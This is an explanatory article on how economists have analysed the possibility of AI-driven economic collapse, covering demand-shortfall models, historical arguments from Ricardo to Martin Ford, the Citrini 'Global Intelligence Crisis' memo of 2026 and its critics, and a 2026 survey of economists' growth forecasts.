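# Economists and AI-driven economic collapse: what the literature on full automation contains and why it says little about the worst outcomes

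## What an AI-driven economic collapse would mean, and the economics needed to judge it

An AI-driven economic collapse is a hypothetical crisis in which artificial intelligence takes over paid work so fast that people lose the income to buy what businesses make, so production shrinks. A scenario from the investment research firm Citrini brought the idea to a wide audience in February 2026, but its component ideas are about two centuries old. Academic economists who model transformative AI usually find faster growth instead, with a smaller share of income going to workers. Transformative AI means AI that can do most or all paid work, with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Many of these economists study the limiting case of full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs.

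### Four meanings of collapse

Public debate uses "collapse" for at least four events, and any of them can happen without the others.

An output collapse is a large and lasting fall in real gross domestic product (GDP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces in a year.

Output can rise during mass unemployment if machines produce more than the people they replace. For example, in the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI raises productivity while displaced workers search for jobs in other occupations.

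In a wage collapse, people may keep their jobs but earn far less. Total wages are output multiplied by the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers. If output grows tenfold, total wages halve if the labor share drops from 60 to 3 percent, but double if it drops only to 12 percent. This is why Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude in their review of the growth literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, that full automation would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share, but leave open whether wages would rise or fall.

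A financial crash is a sudden fall in the prices of shares, bonds or property, often with a wave of defaults. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they can halve while current production barely changes. A crash could happen if AI disappoints investors, or if it works well enough to replace workers who then can't repay their loans.

Human extinction is a separate case from all of these. It would also end economic output, but it would result from a failure to control AI or from its misuse, and no policy on wages or spending would affect that risk. Economists who study it mostly ask how much society should spend to prevent it.

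Of these outcomes, growth, wages and the labor share get most of the attention in the literature, and displacement gets a good deal. Extinction appears occasionally as a safety risk, while output collapse and financial crashes are rarely covered. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, including income distribution, safety risks and transition dynamics. Neither a fall in output nor a crash is on the list, though a study of the transition could include both. In Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which summarizes a conference volume of sixteen studies, "collapse" refers to a collapse of information, which could happen if AI weakens the incentive to produce original knowledge. For *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*,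 the economist Alex Imas read the papers behind the main growth forecasts and found no discussion of a collapse in demand.

### Income, spending and saving

A toy economy can illustrate the few macroeconomic ideas needed to judge these scenarios. Suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade can produce goods worth 100 a year. When firms sell all 100, their revenue becomes income, either as wages for workers or as profits, rent and interest for owners. GDP is therefore both total spending and total income.

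Suppose workers receive 60 and owners 40, a labor share of 60 percent. The two groups differ in their marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the part of an extra dollar of income that a person spends on consumption. Imas uses 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners, since richer people have already met more of their wants. If those fractions apply to all income, households consume 62 and save 38. Firms can sell the full 100 only if someone spends the other 38, which in this economy must go to investment, meaning purchases of machines, buildings and other equipment.

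Now automation cuts the labor share to 30 percent while the economy can still produce 100.

| | Labor share 60% | Labor share 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers consume | 54 | 27 |
| Owners consume | 8 | 14 |
| Households save | 38 | 59 |
| Investment needed to sell 100 | 38 | 59 |

If investment stays at 38, firms sell only 79. They cut production to 79, incomes fall to 79, and households then consume about 32, so total spending falls to about 70. Each further round of cuts is smaller, and output settles near 64. In this demand shortfall, spending is too low to buy what the economy could produce, so workers and machines stand idle. But if investment rises to 59, output stays at 100 and the extra machines raise it in later years. The same shift of income from workers to owners can therefore lead to a slump or a boom, depending on investment.

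In standard theory, the interest rate determines which outcome occurs. Lower rates make more investment projects worthwhile. The natural rate of interest is the rate at which desired saving equals desired investment when the economy is at full capacity. Suppose firms in the toy economy would invest 38 at a rate of 3 percent, 50 at zero, and 59 only at minus 2 percent. If automation raises desired saving at full capacity from 38 to 59, it pushes the natural rate from 3 percent to minus 2 percent. A central bank cannot cut its own rate far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. Investment therefore stays at 50, and output settles near 85. The result depends on how strongly investment responds to lower rates, and AI may itself create many things worth investing in.

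### Tasks and substitution

The fall in the labor share was an assumption in the example. Whether it happens depends on how well machines can replace human work. Economists usually study this with task-based models, in which people or machines perform the many tasks that produce output, and automation moves tasks from people to machines.

The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If machine work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to human work and firms use 5 percent more machine work per hour of human work, the elasticity is about 0.5, and the machines' share of total cost falls. If firms instead use 20 percent more, the elasticity is about 2, and that share rises.

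The elasticity also limits how much automation can add to output. Take a product that needs an amount $a$ of machine tasks and an amount $b$ of human tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights:

$$Y = \left(0.5\,a^{-1} + 0.5\,b^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

With one unit of each, output is 1. Ten times as much machine work raises output to about 1.8, and no amount of machine work can raise it past 2. The human task has become a bottleneck, a task that AI cannot speed up and that limits total output. This benefits the people who do it. If firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the tenfold increase raises workers' share of income from 50 to 91 percent. With an elasticity of 2, output has no ceiling. The same increase in machine work raises output to about 4.3 and cuts workers' share from 50 to 24 percent, although their total pay still doubles. Under full automation, machines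 can also do the human task, so workers lose the protection the bottleneck gave them.

### Long-run growth and short-run demand

In a long-run growth model, output depends on how much the economy can supply with its workers, capital and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined. Prices and interest rates have time to adjust, so firms sell whatever they can produce and all saving becomes investment. The rise in saving from 38 to 59 would therefore fund more machines. In a short-run demand model, firms produce only what they expect to sell, so output can fall even if every factory and data center stays intact.

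A growth model of this kind therefore cannot produce a demand shortfall, however extreme the automation, so the absence of shortfalls in its results is not evidence that they won't happen. An earlier version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* explicitly limited its focus to long-run impacts "rather than transition dynamics". Short-run models have the opposite weakness. Their simplest versions hold investment and institutions fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two but hard to defend over decades.

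Output can still fall in a long-run model if wages are the main source of saving and wages drop, because the economy then builds less capital and ends up able to produce less. A decline can therefore come from either of two nearly opposite conditions, too little saving to maintain the capital stock or more saving than investment can absorb.

### The fear before 2012

In 1821, the English economist David Ricardo worked through an example of falling output in a chapter on machinery that he added to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had previously believed that labor-saving machines benefited everyone, because the capital that had employed the displaced workers would still be available to employ them elsewhere. In his counterexample, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 invested in buildings and tools and £13,000 used to pay wages. Each year the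 workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which covers their wages and leaves £2,000 of profit.

One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth £7,500. The capitalist takes the usual £2,000 profit, which leaves only £5,500 for next year's wages. From then on the business yields £7,500 a year instead of £15,000, but the profit is still £2,000, so the owner has no reason to object. In modern terms, total income has halved and the labor share has fallen from 87 to 73 percent.

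This decline happens because the machine absorbed resources that used to support workers, and customers play no part in it. Ricardo thought it would seldom last, because cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, the new savings would soon exceed the income originally lost, and in practice inventions arrive gradually. He opposed discouraging machinery because he thought doing so would send capital abroad. He also described a case closer to modern worries, in which a farmer feeds horses instead of men and the demand for labor falls even though output may rise.

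During the Depression, John Maynard Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) for job losses when ways of saving labor arrive faster than new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, with perhaps a fifteen-hour working week. He also complained that the banking system had kept interest rates from falling as fast as equilibrium required, which is close to the natural-rate problem described above.

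Keynes thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, though their desire to outdo others could be insatiable. Ricardo, following Adam Smith, held that people want only so much food but will always want more comforts and ornaments. The disagreement matters for demand because if rich owners always find something more to buy, their spending can replace workers' spending.

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, was gloomier. In the subtitle of his Scientific American essay, *The Distribution of Work and Income* (1982), he warned that an economy can suffer when displaced workers lose their purchasing power. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes him imagining humanity suddenly back in Eden, with all goods produced without work. Nobody would earn wages, and "everyone would starve in Paradise" until new income policies arrived. Leontief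 also compared workers to horses. Once tractors were good enough, farmers could not save their horses' jobs by feeding them less, but workers, unlike horses, can vote.

Leontief's fear of ever-rising unemployment did not come true. The US rate stood above 10 percent from September 1982 to June 1983, but Conversable Economist lists several later periods when it was 5.5 percent or lower. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that median real wages have not fallen either. Inequality did grow, which fits Leontief's argument about who receives the gains.

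The software entrepreneur Martin Ford's 2009 book *The Lights in the Tunnel* gives the most direct version of the demand argument. The news report *Imagining a future when machines have all the jobs* (2013) describes the book's scenario, in which machines leave 75 percent of American workers unemployed by 2089 and consumer spending collapses, partly because those who still have jobs save everything they can. In *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think*, Ford (2013) reasons that only people and governments buy final products. A robot uses energy and spare parts, but its owner pays for those to produce something to sell, and will switch the robot off if nobody is buying. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of US GDP, so an economy that automates away its wages also removes the market for what it produces.

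Ford was replying to the economist Paul Krugman, who had suggested that society could grow ever richer with all the gains going to whoever owns the robots. Accounting alone does not settle their disagreement. When a machine replaces a worker, the wage becomes profit for the owner or a lower price for the customer, and output falls only if the people who gain spend and invest too little. Ford argues that businesses invest only when they expect future consumers. That is plausible for car factories, but less clear for an economy whose owners want things that ordinary consumers never bought.

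### Why past automation did not end in collapse

The usual explanation for the failure of these predictions is that people gain new tasks that offset the ones they lose, an effect called reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) model both effects in *Automation and New Tasks*. Automation takes tasks away from labor, while new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines raise the demand for labor and its share of income.

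In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured the new work directly. They identified the job titles added to successive editions of an index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the titles people write on their forms. The Bureau added fingernail technicians in 2000, for example, and wind turbine technicians in 2010. They estimate that roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The figure is approximate because the Bureau does not count the workers under each title, so the researchers inferred employment from the share of titles that were new. Technology was only one source of these jobs. Sommelier and drama therapist jobs probably owe more to rising incomes and changing tastes.

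The same research is less reassuring about recent decades. Autor and colleagues matched patents to occupations and found that employment shrank where inventions replaced workers' tasks and grew where inventions improved what workers produced. The first effect appears to have strengthened since 1980 without a matching increase in the second, though they caution that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion. Acemoglu and Restrepo likewise attribute the slower employment growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement of workers by automation, slower creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth.

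Reinstatement also depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks, at least for a while. Full automation rules that out by definition, so the historical record provides little evidence about it. Short of full automation, the issue is how quickly new work appears. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) accept that past displacement has largely corrected itself, but point out that displaced workers are also customers, and they have less to spend while they wait for new work.

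## The Citrini memo of February 2026 and how economists answered it

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) also starts from displaced workers who spend less. Citrini published it on February 22, 2026 as a memo dated June 30, 2028 that looks back on two years of crisis. Most people know it as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, is a former Los Angeles paramedic who became the top finance writer on Substack, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*. The idea came from his co-author, Alap Shah. They call the memo a scenario, "not a prediction".

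### The scenario

The story starts in the software industry. By mid-2026, AI coding agents are good enough for companies to write programs they used to rent, and one large customer wins a 30 percent discount by threatening to do so. Software suppliers lay off staff to protect their profits and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and because suppliers often charge per user, those layoffs also reduce the suppliers' sales. In 2027, AI shopping agents start to hurt insurers, real estate agents, food delivery apps and card companies, which all earn money from people who don't bother to compare prices.

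Falling sales would normally make companies invest less. Citrini argues that a recession would instead give them more reason to buy AI, as a way to cut costs. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen.

The displaced workers take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber on $45,000, and people like her push down pay for existing drivers. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they are next. Citrini puts the top 10 percent of earners at more than half of US consumer spending, so in the memo a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their margins, which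 leads to more layoffs. Citrini calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake".

Loans to software companies start to default in the third quarter of 2027, the stock market crashes in November, and by mid-2028 investors have begun to doubt even the safest mortgages. On the memo's date, unemployment is 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies is 38 percent below its October 2026 peak. The labor share has fallen from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent.

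The memo is less clear about what happens to output. GDP grows quickly in 2026, and Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. By mid-2027, real GDP has fallen for two quarters in a row, but Citrini does not say by how much. Yet in the passage on government revenue in 2028, Citrini describes the output as "still there", with the gains going to the owners of capital and computing power. The memo therefore describes a recession, a stock market crash and unemployment at about the level of 1982, but not clearly an output collapse.

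### The market reaction

The social media post that launched the memo drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street*. On February 23, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 822 points, or 1.7 percent, while the S&P 500 lost 1.0 percent and the Nasdaq 1.1 percent, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026).

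Some companies' shares fell much further. Small (2026) reports in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that IBM fell 13 percent in its worst day since 2000, and that the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9 percent. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* reported that American Express fell 7.2 percent and Capital One 8.8 percent, and attributed these losses to fears that AI could slow spending by people with high incomes. KKR, a large manager of private investment funds, fell 8.9 percent.

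There was other bad news besides the memo. President Trump had announced over the weekend that he would raise a new temporary tariff from 10 to 15 percent. Fund managers' shares had been falling since the previous week, after a report that their competitor Blue Owl was restricting withdrawals, according to another *Stock Market Update*. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics blogger Noah Smith links IBM's fall to Anthropic's announcement that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language.

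Smith doubts that the memo told professional analysts anything new about Visa or Mastercard. He suspects that traders read it, got scared and sold shares in the companies it mentioned. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the sell-off may have been the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction. A one-day loss of 1 percent is also weak evidence that investors expected a loss of 38 percent.

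### "Ghost GDP" and the accounting reply

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone. If a data center does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owners receive the revenue. They consume part of it and save the rest, and those savings finance investment. Citadel Securities, one of Wall Street's largest trading firms, published a similar reply by Frank Flight. *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) argues that if measured output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too.

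This defeats "Ghost GDP" as Citrini defines it. Even unsold goods count as a purchase, by the company that made them.

But the identity holds at every level of output. In the toy economy of the previous section, spending equals income when production is 100 and still does after the slump has cut production to 64. The identity rules out a boom in which nobody receives the money, but not Citrini's 2027 recession, in which output and income fall together. *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a reply by the economist Tyler Cowen on Marginal Revolution, appeals to Say's law, the principle that producing goods generates the income to buy them. This argument has the same weakness, because people who receive income don't have to spend it.

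Albrecht's stronger point is that data centers absorb the owners' savings. He notes that Citrini's scenario requires consumer spending to collapse while investment booms. But by the memo's own numbers, that boom looks too small to offset the fall in consumption. In the memo, the largest technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centers, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Flight puts AI investment in early 2026 at $650 billion, so the increase is at most about $150 billion a year. In a $28 trillion economy, a ten-point fall in the labor share moves about $2.8 trillion a year from workers to owners. At the toy economy's spending rates, consumption would drop by almost $2 trillion.

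Those rates are rough, and other investment, exports or more spending by the owners could fill part of the gap. So could the government. In the memo, federal tax receipts run 12 percent below the official projection while benefit payments rise. Citrini treats this as a budget problem, but a deficit of that kind also leaves households with more money to spend than they would otherwise have, which partly slows the loop without any new law.

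### Prices as the brake

Albrecht thinks the price system is the missing brake. When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left over for something else. Josh Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, imagines households spending the savings on better vacations, home renovations and longer summer camps, which would create jobs in those businesses. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, agrees that people who lose out will cut their spending, but expects lower prices to raise other Americans' real incomes and lead them to spend more.

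Citrini's own examples partly support them. When the company in the memo cuts its costs from $105 million to $90 million, its employees lose $30 million. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. When dozens of new competitors wipe out the margins of food delivery apps, drivers and customers gain much of what the apps lose. Citrini follows the losses through the rest of the economy but mostly leaves out the gains.

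The price argument is weaker for the whole economy than for a single market. If only haircuts get cheaper, customers' incomes stay the same and they can afford more. If wages and prices fall together everywhere, the average person may be able to buy no more than before, so spending has to recover in some other way. Cowen mentions the Pigou effect, in which falling prices raise the real value of people's wealth and encourage them to spend it. The central bank could also encourage spending by cutting interest rates.

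Both can work too slowly or fail. Mortgage payments stay the same in dollars when wages fall, so a 10 percent fall in wages makes a mortgage 11 percent larger relative to income. Lenders gain in real terms what borrowers lose, but borrowers tend to spend more of each extra dollar, so total spending tends to fall. Falling prices can also keep rate cuts from working. If the central bank has cut its rate to zero and prices are falling by 3 percent a year, the real interest rate is still 3 percent, while the toy economy needed a real rate of minus 2 percent. Fornaro and Wolf, who study automation and monetary policy, likewise find that weak demand lowers the natural rate. They suggest employment subsidies and cuts in labor taxes to complement monetary policy.

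A company can lay off a department in a single quarter, but its customers benefit only once competitors force it to lower its prices. If employed professionals save more out of fear in the meantime, total spending can fall even though most people will eventually be better off.

Cowen doesn't expect a liquidity trap, which is when monetary policy can no longer raise spending. He thinks a trap would require very poor prospects for both investment and consumption, whereas rapid AI progress would give people extraordinary new products to buy. His argument is convincing when applied to people with savings or shares in AI companies, but less convincing when applied to the product manager who now earns a quarter of her old salary.

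The memo doesn't really establish a liquidity trap either. In its scenario, the yield on ten-year government bonds falls only from 4.3 to 3.2 percent in the months before the recession, which suggests that the Federal Reserve still has room to cut. Citrini argues that cuts wouldn't help, because they can't make human intelligence scarce again. But this confuses a loss of earning power, which rate cuts can't reverse, with a shortage of total spending, which rate cuts and payments to households are designed to fix. Smith thinks that if AI did crash the economy, "we know how to deal with it". Axios also doubts that Washington would respond to a rise in unemployment as feebly as it does in the memo.

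### How fast and how far the disruption spreads

Flight also argues that replacing office work on a large scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, and that the extra demand would raise its price until human workers were cheaper for some tasks. In the memo, however, an AI agent that costs $200 a month can replace the product manager who earns $180,000 a year. That is a 75-fold difference in cost, so the price of computing would have to rise enormously to save that job. A shortage of data centers could still slow the loop by limiting how many agents companies can run.

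He also cites evidence that adoption was gradual. Daily use of generative AI at work looked stable in survey data, and job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier. KPMG's *June 2026 jobs report* (2026) recorded an unemployment rate of 4.2 percent, although the rate had edged down mainly because people left the labor force. Citrini itself was "medium-term bullish" on the US economy that month in *Macro Memo* (2026). None of this tests the scenario, because in it stocks rise until October 2026 and the recession comes in 2027.

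Albrecht argues that the memo's basic mistake is generalizing from a few exposed companies to an economy with 160 million workers and 6 million firms. When ServiceNow, a software supplier in the memo, loses revenue, its customers save money. Hospitals, builders and government agencies also change far more slowly than software companies. He adds that people would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks even if AI were better at all of them, though that does not guarantee good pay.

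The scale of the job losses supports him. A rise in unemployment from 4.3 to 10.2 percent would put roughly ten million more people out of work, so the layoffs would have to spread well beyond software. But AI wouldn't have to affect most firms directly. If high earners do as much of the spending as Citrini says, their lost income would quickly hurt restaurants, builders and shops that have never used an AI agent.

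Krugman can't think of a case in which technological disruption of an industry caused an economic crisis. Streaming destroyed video rental stores within a few years without causing one, and the technology boom of the 1990s led to a recession only when it ended. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a less comforting precedent, the "Engels' pause" of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when British output per person rose while wages stagnated. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky cited it in Citrini's favor. It supports the memo's claim that workers can miss out on the gains for a long time, but output grew throughout, so it counts against the claim that their losses must drag the economy down.

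Flight ends his reply by listing what a sustained fall in demand would require: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labor, no fiscal response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power. That list is too demanding. Earlier in the reply, he gives a looser condition, that labor income falls and no rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand makes up for it. The looser condition follows from the accounting, and ordinary recessions have met it without AI. The strict list fits a slump of decades better than one of a year or two.

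### Private credit and mortgages

Citrini's memo also describes how the financial system could turn a moderate fall in spending into a severe one. It begins with private credit, which is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks. By Citrini's figures, the market grew from under $1 trillion in 2015 to over $2.5 trillion in 2026, and a meaningful share went to software and technology companies whose lenders expected customers to keep renewing. In the memo, the customer service software company Zendesk breaks the terms of a $5 billion loan in 2027 because AI resolves complaints without its product.

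The funds are supposed to be safe because their investors can't withdraw money for years. But managers such as Apollo and KKR also own life insurers and have invested policyholders' retirement savings in the same loans. As defaults spread, regulators tell insurers to hold more capital against such loans. The insurers must then raise money or sell assets when few investors are buying. Because they have passed some of the risk to affiliates in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, nobody can tell who will bear the losses.

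Mortgages come next in the memo's scenario. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assume that a borrower's income will hold up for as long as thirty years. The borrowers in the memo have excellent credit and put 20 percent down. When their incomes drop, they keep paying the mortgage by cutting almost everything else, so their spending falls well before any default. By June 2028, home prices are down 11 percent in San Francisco, but mortgage delinquencies are still far below their 2008 levels. Citrini fears a full mortgage crisis later that year, in which stocks could fall by a total of close to 57 percent.

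The direct losses up to June 2028 look manageable. Fund executives in the memo put software at 7 to 13 percent of their assets. Even at 13 percent of the whole private credit market, software would account for $325 billion, and losing half of that would equal about 0.6 percent of annual GDP. A buyer who paid 20 percent up front on a $1 million house in San Francisco owes at most $800,000. After an 11 percent fall the house is worth $890,000, so an owner who can't keep paying can usually sell it and repay the loan.

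The stock market losses would also reduce spending by less than one might expect. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, cites a standard estimate that each dollar of lost stock wealth reduces consumption by about 2 cents. Households own about $40 trillion of shares, so a 38 percent fall would cut their spending by around $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of GDP.

These sums leave out contagion. Forced sales reduce the value of similar assets at other institutions, and lenders who can't tell which borrowers are in trouble may stop lending to sound ones as well. Private credit was showing signs of strain when the memo appeared. In Citi's *CIO Weekly Bulletin* for wealthy clients, Moore, Dequadros and Puckette (2026) expected defaults to rise gradually from low levels, and recommended close attention to funds that let investors withdraw some of their money. Blue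 Owl's recent restrictions on withdrawals had shown the risk in such funds. Part of the market was therefore open to a rush of withdrawals, which Citrini overlooked in describing the capital as locked up.

Few of the replies dealt with any of this in detail, though Krugman came closest. He can see AI causing a recession only if the firms or workers who lose from it carry so much debt that they cut spending by much more than the winners raise theirs, and he finds no evidence of that. Citrini's professionals with large mortgages might fit his description, but the memo doesn't compare their spending cuts with the winners' gains. Albrecht accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, but says Citrini never offers a specific story of why one would overcome the usual stabilizing forces. That is unfair, since the chain from software loans to insurers and mortgages is such a story, even if Citrini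 doesn't quantify it. Smith sees two "vaguely plausible" ways for an AI productivity boom to crash the economy, but thinks neither is very likely. He also points out that Citrini uses no explicit model, so readers can't tell which assumptions produce the crash.

Economists also don't seem to have published a model that follows AI job losses through private credit, insurers and mortgages to total output. Related research covers parts of this chain. For example, Imas cites work by Mian, Straub and Sufi on "indebted demand", in which a shift of income from borrowers to savers weakens spending. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) examines how AI could threaten financial stability and concludes that household debt is not the central channel. It gives more weight to loans for data centers, the valuation of private companies and the dependence of AI firms on one another as customers and suppliers.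 But its subject is a possible bubble in AI investment, where the danger is that AI earns too little to justify its cost, whereas the borrowers in Citrini's scenario default because AI works.

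## What economists forecast: the 2026 survey and the estimates behind it

Few of the economists who answered Citrini gave numerical forecasts of their own. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts for the US economy from a larger group. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median economist expects growth to stay near its recent rate. Even if AI advances very fast, the economists' median forecast is only 3.5 percent a year by the middle of the century.

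The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than a typical opinion poll. The sample is weaker, because only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel prize winners and other prominent names. Few senior or North American economists took part, so the researchers gave their answers more weight. The weighting lowered the headline median forecast for growth in 2050 with very fast AI progress from 4.0 percent to 3.5 percent.

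### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines a guess about how capable AI will become with a guess about what that will do to the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030.

In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes good literature reviews but rarely solves hard research problems. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could, and robots can load a dishwasher in any American home. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI, automated researchers finish years of work in days or months, and robots do the full range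 of factory work.

In the scenarios, AI counts as having a capability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenarios don't specify how widely AI is adopted, so respondents could assume that regulation or habit would keep companies from using what AI can do.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The other groups' averages for the rapid scenario were similar, ranging from 13 percent among superforecasters to 18 percent among the public.

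### Growth, work and wealth in 2050

Respondents first gave forecasts that took every scenario into account, then separate forecasts for each scenario. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050, with growth rates averaged over the previous five years.

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid AI | AI experts, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
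| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Labor share | 55.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 40.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Labor force participation is the fraction of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It would fall even without much AI, because the population is aging. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and attribute a little over half of the drop, or about ten million jobs, to AI. Economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in the rapid case, so most of the people who lose work would leave the labor force and no longer count as unemployed.

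These changes are large but have precedents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, the US last had ten years of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001. The richest tenth last held 80 percent of the country's wealth in 1939, and labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. No group's median came close to the 30 percent annual growth that some models of full automation produce.

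The median forecasts don't fit together very well. In the rapid case, GDP in 2050 would be about 2.3 times its 2025 level. Even with a labor share of 45 percent, total pay would rise by almost 90 percent, yet the median household's income would rise by only 24 percent. Population growth explains some of that gap. The economists may also expect high earners to receive most of the extra pay, or their answers to separate questions may be inconsistent with each other.

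In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason AI that beats people at most tasks would add only about a percentage point to growth. One pointed out that the median manufacturing company took fifty years to switch to electricity. Others cited shortages of power and chips, trade wars and an aging population. Their forecasts of AI use are also consistent with slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms every freelance programmer, they expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

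### Who forecast falling output

Respondents gave a median forecast for GDP growth, along with a 10th and a 90th percentile, the values they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below and a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's three numbers and pooled the curves. The pooled curve for economists shows how likely they thought it was that growth would average below zero over five years, leaving the economy smaller than it started. That would be an output collapse by most standards, since the US avoided it even in the five years after 2007.

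| Chance of negative average growth | Overall | Rapid AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049 | 7.2% | 4.4% |

A quarter of the economists surveyed put at least a 10 percent chance on average growth of minus 0.5 percent or worse in the late 2040s, without assuming any particular scenario. As a group, though, they think rapid AI progress makes falling output slightly less likely.

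The curves are a poor guide to rare disasters, though. A bell curve can't represent the view that AI will probably cause a boom but might cause a crash. And someone who sees an 8 percent chance of collapse can truthfully give a 10th percentile of plus 1 percent, and the survey would then not record that worry.

The lower tail also mixes very different events. Respondents were instructed to enter minus 100 percent if the question stopped making sense, for example because human economic activity had ceased. One economist entered that figure for the 10th percentile in 2050, citing at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. One superforecaster did the same, citing a 40 percent chance of human extinction if AI reaches human-level general intelligence.

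At least one economist described something close to Citrini's scenario. This person's median forecast for the rapid case in 2050 was growth of 3.5 percent, with a 10th percentile of minus 2 percent. The economist explained that AI might spread faster than society can adapt, so that "consumer spending collapses as gains concentrate without adequate redistribution". Another economist, who expected growth of only 1.5 percent by 2030, argued that production needs demand as well as supply, and that greater inequality would hold demand back. Karger and colleagues published the full reasoning of only five economists on GDP, and these are two of them. They chose the texts for quality, so the sample can't show how common the concern is, only that some economists share it.

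### What the survey did not ask

The growth questions cover average annual growth in 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049. If GDP fell by 5 percent in one year and then grew by 4 percent in each of the next four, the average would be 2.1 percent, about what most official forecasters expect for the late 2020s. A recession like Citrini's could therefore begin and end within the first period without much effect on the answers. A slump in the 2030s would fall between the two periods.

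Respondents also gave no forecasts of consumer spending, investment, share prices or loan defaults, so the survey doesn't show how they think falling wages would affect the rest of the economy. The researchers treated median growth forecasts below minus 2 percent or above 30 percent as possible typing errors, so an expert who forecast a severe contraction would have been asked to check that answer, but could keep it.

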